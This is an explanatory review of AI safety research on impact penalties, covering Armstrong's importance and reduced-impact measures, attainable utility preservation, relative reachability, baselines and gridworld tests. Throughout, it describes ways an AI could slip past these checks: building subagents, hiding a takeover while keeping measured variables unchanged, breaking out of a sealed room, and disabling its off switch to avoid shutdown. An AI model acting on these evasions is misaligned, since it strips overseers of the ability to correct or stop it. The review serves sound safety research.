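Armstrong considers how an AI might evade a restriction relying on this definition. A could run the positions of all the atoms in the solar system through a cryptographic hash, a function whose output changes completely if any part of the input changes, and base its behaviour on the result. Every atom would then matter enormously, and A would no longer stand out. Armstrong responds by imagining the solar system without A. The atoms' positions lose their importance, which shows that they mattered only because of A.

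This works if the designers know which object to remove, as they do when A is their own machine. It helps less when the agent still has to be found. Demski (2023), in *Meaning & Agency*, raises a similar difficulty for measures that compare an agent's results with what would have happened without its agency. Constructing that baseline means forgetting about the agent while keeping the rest of one's picture of the world, and Demski suspects that an algorithm for doing this would need its own "agency detector".

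A could also create many independent subagents, so that none was especially important. Armstrong would then look for a strong concentration of importance that later disperses. A can spread out its influence once it is running, but it can't easily hide how much depended on the moment of its creation. Armstrong thinks this puts AIs at a disadvantage, at least in theory, and describes the definition as underspecified rather than easy to hack.

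A commenter on the post observed that Armstrong had really defined powerful things. A meteor about to hit a city would be very important to the observer even though it isn't an agent, while the observer would leave a subagent that did nothing of consequence out of the message. Armstrong had already conceded that the definition doesn't exactly identify agents, but anything it picks out by mistake must also be very important. He later wrote, in *The subagent problem is really hard*, that the method "more properly detects influential decisions", which may include a decision to create a subagent. This is a serious fault if the aim is to enforce a ban on creating subagents, but it matters much less if the aim is to limit influence, because the method misses only things that make little difference.

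### Turning importance into a limit

In a follow-up post, *Agents detecting agents: counterfactual versus influence*, Armstrong uses importance to limit A's influence "through subagents or other means". He notes that people can give examples of agents even if they can't define them. By the time anyone can build a dangerous AI, they could probably also describe an unrestricted maximiser, M, which would expand through space and use everything it found. If A had any real influence, M would eventually discover it or find its plans obstructed. So if M would consider A unimportant, A almost certainly is. Nobody has to build M, because A only has to estimate what would happen if M existed.

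Armstrong then requires A to be much less important than M, and about equally important whether or not M exists. To measure A's importance, he takes a goal such as making staples and asks how much the goal's expected success depends on whether A is on. He repeats this for a very wide range of goals and uses the largest difference as A's score. The range has to exclude goals like "make staples if A is on and paperclips if it is off", which would make A hugely important for a trivial reason.

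Designers could also use a person as the scale, by requiring that turning A on matter no more than a particular person's death. This is easier to imagine than a comparison with M, but how much influence it allows depends on who the person is, since some people's deaths have started wars.

The proposal relies on a long list of assumptions, and Armstrong thought it "moderately unlikely" that a universal measure of importance exists. Without one, the proposal depends on the range of goals, and he warns that designers would have to take extra care not to leave gaps in which A could still have a large impact. The difficulty therefore shifts from defining agents to choosing what to measure, which is probably progress because designers can widen the range without anticipating what kind of subagent A will build.

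It also fits AlexMennen's suspicion that removing the incentive to use subagents would be easier than preventing their creation. If D counts everything SA does, A can't lower its penalty by delegating, though it may still build subagents for other reasons. But if D misses what SA does, the penalty gives A a new reason to build one. As a participant in the 2020 discussion pointed out, an impact penalty is supposed to hinder the agent, so spending a few turns neutralising it should generally be worthwhile.

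Armstrong himself cautioned in 2015 that the limit on influence "may not be robust". The definition of influence might have loopholes, and because the penalty allows subagents, some could already be running when A finds a loophole. Designers therefore have to check, for each definition of D, whether A can use a subagent to make a large change to the world while keeping D small.

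## Measuring influence by changes in the world

The earliest definitions of D compare two versions of the future, one with the AI and one without it. *The mathematics of reduced impact* (Armstrong, 2012) describes a "master" AI whose only action is writing the source code of a "disciple" AI. The disciple then acts in the world, and the master's penalty depends on how much the world differs from one in which a random event had erased the code. Because the master influences the world only through the disciple, a penalty that left out the effects of subagents would measure none of the master's influence.

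### An AI that might not have switched on

Armstrong and Levinstein use a similar random event to define the world without A. The signal that turns A on travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, so not-X gives the world without A. Since not-X is an ordinary physical event, A can predict what would follow from it much as it predicts anything else. The designers can make X almost certain, because the probability of an outcome given not-X doesn't depend on how likely not-X is.

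The proposal relies on the penalty to restrain A, but it also puts A in a sealed room to hide whether A is on. If journalists were watching the switch, the futures with A on and off would differ before A had done anything.

The comparison needs a future with no AI in it. If the signal failed, the designers would probably try again, and then both futures would contain A and might look much the same whatever A did. Armstrong and Levinstein mention this difficulty but leave the details to other work. *Low impact* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a related difficulty, which Armstrong noticed first. Two AIs share a task, and each will do all of it if the other stops. Each can then consider its impact negligible, because its own inaction would change almost nothing. An AI could even build its own backup for this purpose. A comparison based on X avoids the problem when A built the backup, since that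 backup doesn't exist in the not-X world, but not when the designers are keeping a second AI in reserve.

### Twenty billion questions

The two futures will eventually differ in the position of almost every atom, whether or not A does anything important, so D has to ignore most differences. Armstrong and Levinstein's main proposal is to compare the futures only on a huge number of varied facts about the world. Their examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They think a superintelligent AI would require millions of these variables, if not billions.

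The values of all the variables in a possible world form a long list, or vector. Two worlds with the same vector belong to the same *cell*, and D treats them as identical. (For a continuous quantity such as air pressure, the designers divide the scale into ranges.) The penalty is then

D = max over cells of |P(cell | X) − P(cell | not-X)|

A estimates how likely each cell is if A is on and how likely it is if A is off, and D is the largest difference between the two estimates across all cells.

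A only needs to estimate the variables' probabilities, so nobody has to measure them. The definitions can also be rough. For example, designers could define the stock exchange's closing numbers as the signal on a particular wire. In a world with no stock exchange, the wire might carry noise, but that would still put the world in a different cell from most worlds that have one. The designers must leave out anything tied directly to A being on, such as A's own electricity consumption. They can include the whole county's consumption if A's share is too small to notice.

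Comparing probabilities also means that most accidents don't count against A. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits. Alice wins by one vote. The breakfast had a large effect, but nobody could have predicted it at the time, so Alice's chance of winning was about the same given X as given not-X. If A had studied the voter and served apricots to elect Alice, the probabilities would have differed and the effect would have counted toward D.

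Armstrong's 2012 post specifies that the AI should estimate the two probabilities first and then subtract. If it instead estimated the difference between the two outcomes directly, it might conclude that its existence will move some hurricane, without knowing where to, and give itself a large penalty. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, considered comparing probabilities a promising way to handle chaotic environments but knew of no method that had done so. The methods they reviewed compared the actual world with one particular course of events.

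This excuse applies less often as A becomes more capable. An AI that can foresee what the apricots will do must count the result, and one that foresees the distant consequences of every small act may find that only doing nothing keeps the penalty low enough.

### What a subagent costs

Suppose the designers use only one variable, which is whether a town council approves a new factory next year. Without A, the council is equally likely to approve or reject it. A builds SA, a program that lobbies the councillors and raises the chance of approval from 0.5 to 0.8. The probability of each of the two cells, approval and rejection, differs by 0.3 between the two futures, so D = 0.3. D would also be 0.3 if A did the lobbying itself, because the formula doesn't depend on who persuaded the council.

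If u is at most 1 and μ is 10, the plan can score no more than 1 − 10 × 0.3 = −2. Doing nothing scores 0, assuming it achieves nothing on the task and changes nothing. So A stays idle rather than build this lobbyist. A weaker SA that raised the chance of approval only to 0.52 would incur a penalty of 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, and A would build it if it added more than 0.2 to u. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) also concludes that using a subagent makes no difference to measures of this kind.

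D can't exceed 1 here, since it is a difference between two probabilities, although Armstrong and Levinstein's general scheme requires a penalty with no upper limit. The limit of 1 does no harm if μ is larger than the most A can gain in u, because a plan with D = 1 then scores worse than doing nothing. The maximum has a more serious problem when D is close to 0.

### How the maximum can miss a total change

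Each cell is one combination of values for all the variables, so there are an enormous number of cells and each is very improbable. Suppose that N cells are equally likely without A, and that SA transforms the world so thoroughly that these become impossible and N other cells become equally likely. The probability of each old cell falls from 1/N to 0 and that of each new cell rises from 0 to 1/N, so the largest gap is 1/N. If N is a million and μ is 10, A's penalty is 0.00001, even though every possible future has been replaced with another.

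Adding variables makes this worse. If we add ten yes-or-no variables to the lobbying example that have nothing to do with the council, each as likely to be yes as no, they split each of the two original cells into 1,024 smaller ones and divide the gap of 0.3 equally among them. D falls to about 0.0003, the penalty falls from 3 to 0.003, and A will now build the lobbyist for almost any benefit.

Armstrong and Levinstein expected the opposite. They argue that each extra variable makes it harder for A to find a high-impact plan, since A has to satisfy every constraint at once. They picture the variables as the sides of a very high-dimensional box that A has to stay inside. That would be right if each variable acted as a separate limit, but in the formula as written, they don't. The paper says "softer" versions of the maximum could also work, so the formula was probably only a first attempt.

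One alternative is to add up the gaps instead of taking the largest, as Armstrong's 2012 post does. Half the sum of the gaps is 1 when SA replaces every cell, and it is 0.3 for the lobbying however many unrelated variables the designers add. But this version can be far too strict. Suppose A's presence moves the probability of each of a billion independent yes-or-no variables from 50% to 50.1%. These shifts might not matter to anyone, but together they would let an observer who saw all the variables tell with near certainty whether A was on. Half the sum would therefore be very close to 1, and A would get about the same penalty as an AI that took over the world.

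Designers could also compare the variables one at a time and use the largest change. This gives 0.3 for the lobbying and only 0.001 for the billion nudges. Naiff and Goel restate twenty billion questions in roughly this way, with features of the world in place of cells. (Their example formula averages the distance between actual and baseline values, so it would give a nonzero result for a random event such as a coin toss even if A had no effect on it.) But comparing variables separately misses changes in how they are related. If SA gained control of two close elections and made the same party win both, each party's chance of winning each election could still be 50%, and D would be zero.

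### Which facts to include

SA can also make any change to parts of the world that no variable covers. The hope is that the variables will be so diverse that nobody can gain much power without changing some of them, so the designers don't have to list everything people value. Naiff and Goel give the example of the Moon, whose disappearance would count as a large impact even for people who don't care about the Moon, because so much else would change with it.

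A subagent can be very powerful before it changes any variable. Twenty billion questions doesn't stop A from building SA inside its own sealed room, since D responds to changes in the world and SA hasn't made any yet. A might also send SA somewhere that the variables don't cover. Launching a small probe towards another star would hardly affect the air pressure in Dhaka, and if no variable describes that star, SA can act there freely. A would gain just as much by going there itself, so this isn't strictly a problem about subagents, but a probe is probably easier to send than A and all its hardware. SA could also wait to act until after the last date that the variables cover.

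SA could instead take over while keeping the variables as they were. The 2012 post acknowledges that a disciple could in theory take over the cosmos with little change in any country's GDP. More plausibly, it could control the instruments the AI uses to measure GDP. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that an AI in control of the world could set the variables to any values, so the penalty has to deter it before it takes control. They rely partly on the bound on u, which makes a takeover a bad gamble if it might disturb thousands of variables along the way.

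In the comments on the 2012 post, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that measures like this would have the opposite effect, because an AI would spread nanotechnology everywhere to cancel the side effects of its existence and keep the world on the path it would otherwise have taken. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that, because u is bounded, the designers only need a D that penalizes massive nanotechnology by more than the AI could gain and still leaves some useful plan worth doing.

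Yudkowsky replied with a story in which an Oracle answers "yes" to a question, the answer makes somebody sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The Oracle realises this, breaks out and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane. Christiano responded that the AI compares probabilities according to its own beliefs, and a sneeze hardly changes the probability of a hurricane. He seems to be right, at least for an Oracle that can't foresee what a sneeze will do. His response is less reassuring about effects that the AI can easily predict.

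*Low impact* raises another objection to relying on prediction, which is that an AI might be allowed to release poisons as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt. Whether it would be allowed depends on the variables used to measure impact. Suppose a poison will kill ten thousand people at random in a country of ten million. If each variable records whether one person survives, no probability changes by more than 0.001, but if a variable records the total number of deaths, the change is obvious.

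Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's example of an AI that calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison.

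These examples suggest that designers can't choose the variables without deciding what matters. Victoria Krakovna, who developed another family of impact measures, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. That removes some of the appeal of the approach, which was supposed to spare designers from specifying human values. Naiff and Goel still think measuring impact is easier than specifying values, because people who disagree about whether an invasion is good will usually agree that it is a large event.

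### How much it matters that the AI is on

Armstrong and Levinstein's second measure resembles Armstrong's score for A's importance, which is the largest difference that A being on makes to the expected success of any of a wide range of goals. In place of goals it uses utility functions, each of which scores possible worlds by some standard:

D = max over v and F of |E(v | F, X) − E(v | F, not-X)|

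Here v is one of the utility functions and F is a set of other facts about the world. If v assigns 1 to worlds in which the council approves the factory and 0 to the rest, SA's lobbying changes the expected score from 0.5 to 0.8, so D is at least 0.3. Unrelated variables don't reduce this difference, because v doesn't depend on them. As before, D is the same whether A or SA did the lobbying.

Conditioning on the facts in F makes it possible to detect influence that cancels out on average. Suppose SA will push the council towards approval if the national football team wins its next match and towards rejection if it loses, and the two results are equally likely. The overall chance of approval stays at 0.5. But given the fact that the team won, approval is more likely with A on than with A off, and D includes this difference. The same method detects the link between the two elections, since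 the result of one now reveals the result of the other.

As with the importance score, the designers have to exclude utility functions that depend directly on whether A is on. They also need to put the remaining functions on a common scale, because doubling all of a function's scores would double its contribution to D. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that A or some other superintelligence could pick a set likely to contain everything humans may care about, and the designers could add a variety of other functions in case the set has gaps. But if A picks the set, it is choosing part of the definition of its own penalty, and it would benefit from leaving out whatever SA is going to change.

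The 2012 post suggests a variation that compares the importance of facts with one another. The name of the next US president normally matters more than the discovery that some complicated combination of lights and sounds can hack a human mind, but the discovery matters more if a superintelligence is about to take over. Penalizing such reversals would force SA to use only facts that were going to be important anyway, and in about the right proportions. Armstrong thought this would be an immense challenge even for a superintelligence, but he had no exact way to measure a fact's importance.

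### Comparing only the shape of the future

As a third measure, designers could compare the overall shape of the probability distributions over futures with A on and with A off, using statistics such as the variance or the number of peaks. With A off, the future could go in many ways, so the probabilities are spread widely, whereas a powerful AI optimising the world would probably concentrate them on a few outcomes that suit it. This comparison requires no variables or utility functions, and designers don't need to examine what any of the possible worlds contain.

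The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, doesn't work here. It becomes infinite when something possible under one distribution is impossible under the other, and A being off is impossible given X. Armstrong and Levinstein mention other divergences that stay finite but don't settle on one.

They also state the weakness of the approach, which is that nobody understands much about what such a comparison measures. A might produce a distribution that is formally similar to the one without it, even though every world in it is optimised for u. For example, if there were a thousand equally likely futures without A, SA could cover the planet with factories and use a lottery to choose among a thousand ways to arrange them. The two distributions would have the same shape, and D could be zero. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that a thorough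 enough set of statistics would prevent this, but SA would only have to match the statistics the designers chose.

### Lowering μ until something happens

The measures based on variables and utility functions also count the effects that the designers want. An AI that cures cancer changes the death rate, and *Low impact* points out that it might then kill enough people to keep the annual number of deaths the same. The obvious way to get useful work from A is to lower μ until it acts, but Armstrong and Levinstein worry that A might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

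| Invented plan | u | D |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Do the job carefully | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Take over | 1 | 0.3 |

At μ = 10, doing nothing is best. The takeover becomes better than doing nothing when μ falls below about 3.3, while the careful plan does so only below 3, where the takeover is always better still. So no value of μ makes A do the job carefully, and if μ is lowered gradually until A acts, A will take over.

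If D were 0.9 for the takeover, A would choose the careful plan for any μ between about 0.6 and 3. The width of this safe range depends on how much larger D is for dangerous plans than for useful ones, and a leak reduces that difference. If a subagent lowers the takeover's measured impact from 0.9 to 0.3, there is no safe range.

Lindner and colleagues note that other common ways of tuning such a weight can also skip a safe range. In *Reduced impact AI* (Armstrong, 2013), which uses a penalty for leaving detectable traces, most weights produce either an ordinary maximiser or "a complicated way of doing nothing". Naiff and Goel add that designers may not notice when they have gone too far, because A may know about long-term effects that the designers can't foresee. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* avoids the search by raising the weight after each violation and lowering it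 otherwise, which suits violations that people can observe and survive.

### A message that the penalty ignores

Designers usually know much more about the benefit they want than about all the harms they fear, so they could keep μ high and exempt the benefit. The 2013 post describes a comet that is heading for Earth and a giant laser that could vaporise it, if a superintelligent AI supplies the coordinates. Saving the planet is an enormous impact, and an ordinary penalty would forbid it. So the designers exempt the AI's message, O, by including it on both sides of the comparison:

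D = max over cells of |P(cell | X, O) − P(cell | not-X, O)|

For this to make sense, the same message has to be possible when A is off. The designers therefore connect the output wire to a noisy gas when A is off, so that the gas's random fluctuations type a message. It will almost certainly be nonsense, but there is a tiny chance that it will be the right coordinates. Daniel Dewey pointed out that anyone who saw correct coordinates after the switch had failed would conclude that the AI had come on in some other way, and wouldn't credit the gas. The formula therefore has to specify that the gas produced the message.

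With this exemption, A is not penalized when the laser destroys the comet, because the laser would also have destroyed it if the gas had typed the same numbers. A is penalized if it builds a robot and sends it out of the room, because the message doesn't account for the robot. But if O contains the program of a subagent, SA, and somebody runs it, D is zero even if SA goes on to take over the world. That person would also have run the program if the gas had typed it, so the two futures are the same.

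Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the message can still be very dangerous, and the 2013 post describes the result as an AI with no back channels rather than a reduced-impact AI. Designers can reduce the danger by accepting only coordinates, which leave little room for a program. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Armstrong's 2017 post about the paper, warned that even a correct coordinate could be dangerous if the AI works out the physics itself, because it might choose one that affects the world through a mechanism nobody intended.

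### Conditioning on success

A narrower exemption covers only a result that people have announced. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that gives stock market advice. If its owners' fortune has grown tenfold after a year, they will announce that the advice was good. D then compares the worlds with A and the announcement to the worlds without A in which the owners followed random advice, got lucky and made the same announcement.

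The lucky worlds shouldn't be too strange. If the AI picks one of a thousand stocks and succeeds when that stock outperforms all the others, a random pick would succeed once in a thousand times. A world in which it does is otherwise quite ordinary, and A's world has to resemble that world. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" because it makes likely something that could have happened anyway.

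This approach restricts subagents much more than exempting the message does. If the advice contained a program that became SA and took over the world, the world would look nothing like one where someone happened to pick a good stock, so D would be large. SA could still help the chosen stock do well if its methods left the measured variables as they would be after a lucky pick.

The condition seems to leave another gap, because D covers only worlds in which the announcement takes place. If u depends on the owners' fortune, SA could make the money by any means and stop the owners from announcing it. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that making the announcement itself the goal would be very dangerous, since an AI can produce an announcement without producing the success.

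### A subagent made to order

Armstrong and Levinstein also consider an arrangement in which the designers would want the AI to write a subagent. It starts with two AIs, Alice and Bob, that aim a laser at an asteroid. Alice supplies the x-coordinate and Bob the y-coordinate. Each has a low-impact goal that applies only to worlds in which the other is off. Alice reasons that if Bob is off, the laser will miss no matter what she does, so giving the correct x-coordinate has almost no impact. Bob reasons the same way about the y-coordinate. Both give the correct coordinate, and the laser hits the asteroid.

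This works only while neither can see the other. If they are robots and meet, each has to act as though the other were off, and their behaviour becomes undefined. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest that Alice could learn general concepts of low impact from the worlds in which Bob is off, such as "don't take over the world" or "don't fill the universe with self-replicating probes". She would then write a subagent that follows these concepts and aims the laser even though Bob is on.

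The subagent might learn too much, and conclude that low impact includes not hitting the asteroid. The designers could probably deal with that by conditioning on the asteroid's deflection. A concept such as "if Bob is off, nothing happens; if Bob is on, a nuclear war starts" is much harder to rule out. It describes low impact perfectly in every world that Alice's penalty covers, but Bob is in fact on. Armstrong had already warned more generally in *High impact from low impact* (2015) that such an AI could create an agent that behaves nicely under the assumption it was given and "completely crazily" in reality.

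The war concept looks artificial, but Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to separate artificial concepts from natural ones. They compare the problem to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as, roughly, green before some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far fits "grue" as well as it fits "green".

A follow-up post, *High impact from low impact, continued* (Armstrong, 2015), proposes fixing this by requiring that the subagent's program contain no sign that Bob's status matters. A program fails the test if a hypothetical superintelligence could deduce that Bob's status matters by reading everything Alice wrote. That would exclude a program that checks whether Bob is on. But Alice could write one that starts the war when the asteroid misses the Earth, which happens only if Bob is on. To exclude that program, the superintelligence would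 have to recognise the asteroid as a stand-in for Bob.

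## Measuring influence by what the agent could achieve

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) thought that penalties that measure influence by facts about the world were probably sensitive to which variables the designers chose and how they measured the distance between two states. From 2018, researchers tried measuring what A is able to do instead. An action then has a large impact if it leaves A much less able to do other things or, in some versions, much more able.

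The two approaches differ most when a change is easy to undo. Suppose a robot can push a box along a wall or wedge it into a corner, where the robot can't get behind it to push it out. Both actions may change about the same number of facts, but only the second takes away some of the robot's options. A penalty based on abilities distinguishes between these actions without anyone having to tell the robot that boxes matter.

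Turner and colleagues add a reason that concerns correcting mistakes. In their example, the designers of a factory robot give it a slightly wrong reward function and will fix it once they notice. Correcting the reward function does little good if the robot has already broken expensive equipment. A broken machine makes it harder to produce every kind of widget, and spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. If abilities tend to rise and fall together like this, the robot can preserve its ability to pursue the right goal without knowing what that goal is.

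The argument concerns the robot's abilities, though, which people may not share. If A locks everyone else out of a building and keeps the key, its own options hardly change.

### Adding up lost and gained abilities

A simple penalty of this kind applies whenever A can no longer return to the baseline state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that the penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. An AI that has to break eggs to make an omelette incurs the full penalty at the first egg, and after that the penalty gives it no reason to avoid breaking anything else.

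Their more general formula adds up the changes in many abilities:

D = Σ w_k f(V_k(actual state) − V_k(baseline state))

Each k is something A might try to do, and V_k is how well A could do it from a given state. The weight w_k sets how much that ability counts, and the function f determines whether losses, gains or both add to the penalty.

*Relative reachability* uses one k for every possible state of the world, and V_k is how easily A can reach that state. The undiscounted version sets V_k to 1 if A can reach the state at all and 0 otherwise. The discounted version sets V_k to γⁿ, where n is the number of moves A needs. Every state has the same weight, 1 divided by the number of states, and f counts only losses.

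Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the formula with an agent that can break one or both of two vases. There are four states: both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. An agent that has broken nothing can reach all four. If it breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach the state with both intact or the one with only the second broken, so D = 2/4. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach three of the four states, so D = 3/4. The simpler penalty would be 1 in each case.

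Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the states with a list of auxiliary rewards, the ones A isn't asked to pursue, and counts gains as well as losses. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

D(s,a) = Σ |Q_k(s,a) − Q_k(s,∅)|

where Q_k(s,a) is how much of auxiliary reward k the agent could obtain if it took action a now and then pursued that reward as well as it could. In their 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues divide this sum by Σ Q_k(s,∅), the total the agent could obtain after doing nothing for a turn, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. A later version divides by the number of auxiliary rewards instead.

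Suppose a robot stands midway between two buttons, each three moves away. Each button has its own auxiliary reward, worth 1 the first time the button is pressed, and γ is 0.9. If the robot waits for a turn, it can attain 0.9⁴, or about 0.656, of either reward. If it steps towards the first button, it can attain 0.9³ = 0.729 of the first reward but only 0.9⁵, about 0.590, of the second. The two changes add up to 0.139, and dividing by 2 × 0.656 gives a penalty of about 0.11. If the robot used its turn to smash one of the buttons from where it stood, it would lose the 0.656 it could have attained from that button, and the penalty would be 0.5.

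The penalty for taking a step is about a fifth of the penalty for smashing a button, which seems too high. With γ = 0.996, the penalty for the step is only 0.004, while the penalty for smashing the button is still 0.5. Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments, where low values of γ made the agent reluctant to move.

The penalty counts gains in what an agent can achieve as well as losses, even though its designers would be glad if it got better at the right goal. Turner and colleagues count gains because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that has been shut down can't obtain any reward, so avoiding shutdown increases its attainable utility for almost every auxiliary reward. Naiff and Goel note that counting gains also discourages an agent from amassing power or improving itself. Krakovna and colleagues point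 out that it can also hinder changes people want.

Relative reachability is roughly a special case of AUP, with one auxiliary reward for each state and a penalty on losses only. But it requires comparing all pairs of states, and a world with a million states has a trillion pairs. The number of calculations for AUP instead grows with the number of auxiliary rewards, which the designers can keep small.

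Naiff and Goel call both measures *indexical* because they depend on what one particular agent could do, and so can miss what a subagent does.

### Choosing a baseline

The most obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a gridworld version of a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who will eat it when it arrives, and the agent earns its reward by walking to a goal square. Taking the dish off the belt doesn't help the agent get there. But once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the sushi exists, so the penalty gives it a reason to take the dish away. Agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty did this, and scored 0 on a scale where the best behaviour scores 1. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*,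 because the agent prevents changes that other people or natural processes would have caused.

The inaction baseline removes the incentive to interfere. If the agent had done nothing from the start, the person would still have eaten the sushi, so the missing dish no longer counts as a difference from the baseline. Every penalty tested with this baseline came close to a perfect score in the restaurant.

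It failed in another gridworld, where the belt carries a vase that will break at the end and the agent earns its reward by taking the vase off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase differs from the baseline, and the agent is penalised on every turn that the vase survives. Its best plan is therefore to rescue the vase, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break, which is called *offsetting*. Agents with discounted relative reachability did this and scored 0. The undiscounted version, with only losses counted, avoided the problem because it penalises only irreversible changes. The agent could always put the vase back, so rescuing it incurred no penalty that the agent would need to offset.

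Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. In this baseline, the agent does nothing on its most recent turn only. The agent may incur a penalty when it lifts the vase off the belt, but on the next turn doing nothing would leave the vase safe, so breaking it would incur a new penalty. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues, every penalty that used this baseline avoided both interference and offsetting.

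### Effects that come later

The stepwise baseline has trouble with delayed effects. Suppose the agent drops a vase from a tall building. On that turn the vase is still intact, and by the time it hits the ground, doing nothing on the previous turn would not have saved it. The agent could therefore break the vase without incurring a penalty for it.

Inaction rollouts are meant to catch such effects. The designers take the state after the agent's action and the state after doing nothing, simulate several more turns of doing nothing from each, and compare the results. The vase breaks in only one of these futures, so the penalty applies when the agent lets go.

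Turner and colleagues show how much difference this can make with an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two turns. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for every turn on which the agent is running. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch immediately is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Doing nothing is worth γ/(1 − γ) = 249, because an agent maximizing this reward could still disable the switch on the next turn. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1. If the comparison is made after a few turns of inaction, the agent is still running in the future where it disabled the switch and off in the other, so the penalty is about 250.

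Their method compares the two futures at a single later turn, so it can miss what happens after that. Krakovna and colleagues instead average over all later turns, giving less weight to those further away.

Rollouts don't solve the whole problem. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent incurs a penalty when it opens the door, because the vase breaks in the rollout. On the next turn, doing nothing would leave the door open, so the broken vase is now part of the baseline. The agent has already been penalized and gains nothing by closing the door to save the vase. In the inaction baseline, the agent never left the house and the vase is intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

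For this reason, the 2020 paper recommends returning to the inaction baseline. But closing the door is also offsetting, and a baseline that encourages it will also encourage the agent to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Naiff and Goel suggest that offsetting is often desirable over a short period but more dangerous over a long one, because people may have made plans that rely on what the agent did. They consider a compromise in which the agent plans for a limited number of turns and compares its plan with doing nothing over those turns. The penalty would still miss effects that appear after the last turn.

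The stepwise baseline also works only if doing nothing is sensible. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If it stops steering at any point, the car will crash, so the baseline always contains a crash. The agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) worry about a worse result, that the agent might conclude that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive choice. The designers could use "follow the road" as the baseline instead, but they would then need a different default for every task, which a general penalty was meant to avoid.

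### What the gridworld tests found

Turner and colleagues tested their design choices in five small gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid:

- **Options:** pushing a crate into a corner for good.
- **Damage:** bumping into a person who is walking back and forth.
- **Correction:** disabling an off switch.
- **Offset:** rescuing a vase and then putting it back on the belt.
- **Interference:** stopping a pallet that is on its way to a person.

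They gave the agent 30 auxiliary rewards, each assigning a random number to every state. They then changed one part of the method at a time to see which tests the agent would fail.

| Method | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability (inaction baseline) | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
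| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, no rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

These failures are what we would expect from the arguments about baselines. AUP interferes with the pallet when it uses a starting-state baseline and puts the vase back when it uses an inaction baseline. The agent disables its off switch if the penalty ignores gains or if there are no rollouts. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains, so the table is better evidence about those choices than about whether to measure states or rewards.

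The random rewards worked surprisingly well, and five were enough in the Options gridworld. If the abilities to pursue different rewards were unrelated, the designers would have needed an enormous number of random rewards before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects". The result supports the claim that these abilities rise and fall together, at least in a world with a few dozen states.

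In a 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested a related method, which rewards the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. It excludes any task that would have become impossible if the agent had done nothing. In worlds without randomness, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline. They also formally defined interference: a penalty or bonus creates an incentive to interfere if an agent with no task could score higher by departing from the baseline policy (for example, doing nothing) than by following it. They proved that their method creates no such incentive in a world without randomness, and discussed the random case separately.

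An exact version of the method caused no side effects or interference in the gridworlds where it could be run. In the largest gridworld, where an agent collects three coins and can trap three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. An agent that used a neural network to estimate the values caused an average of 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the method's reward. This is a large improvement, but the agent still trapped about one box per episode in a world far simpler than any real room.

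### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley released SafeLife in 2019 as a harder test. It uses Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid is alive or dead and its next state depends on how many of its neighbours are alive. Small disturbances can spread across the board in ways that are hard to predict. An agent moves around the board, creating patterns in marked places or removing red ones, and can go on to the next level when it has done enough. Green patterns have no effect on its reward, but the side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

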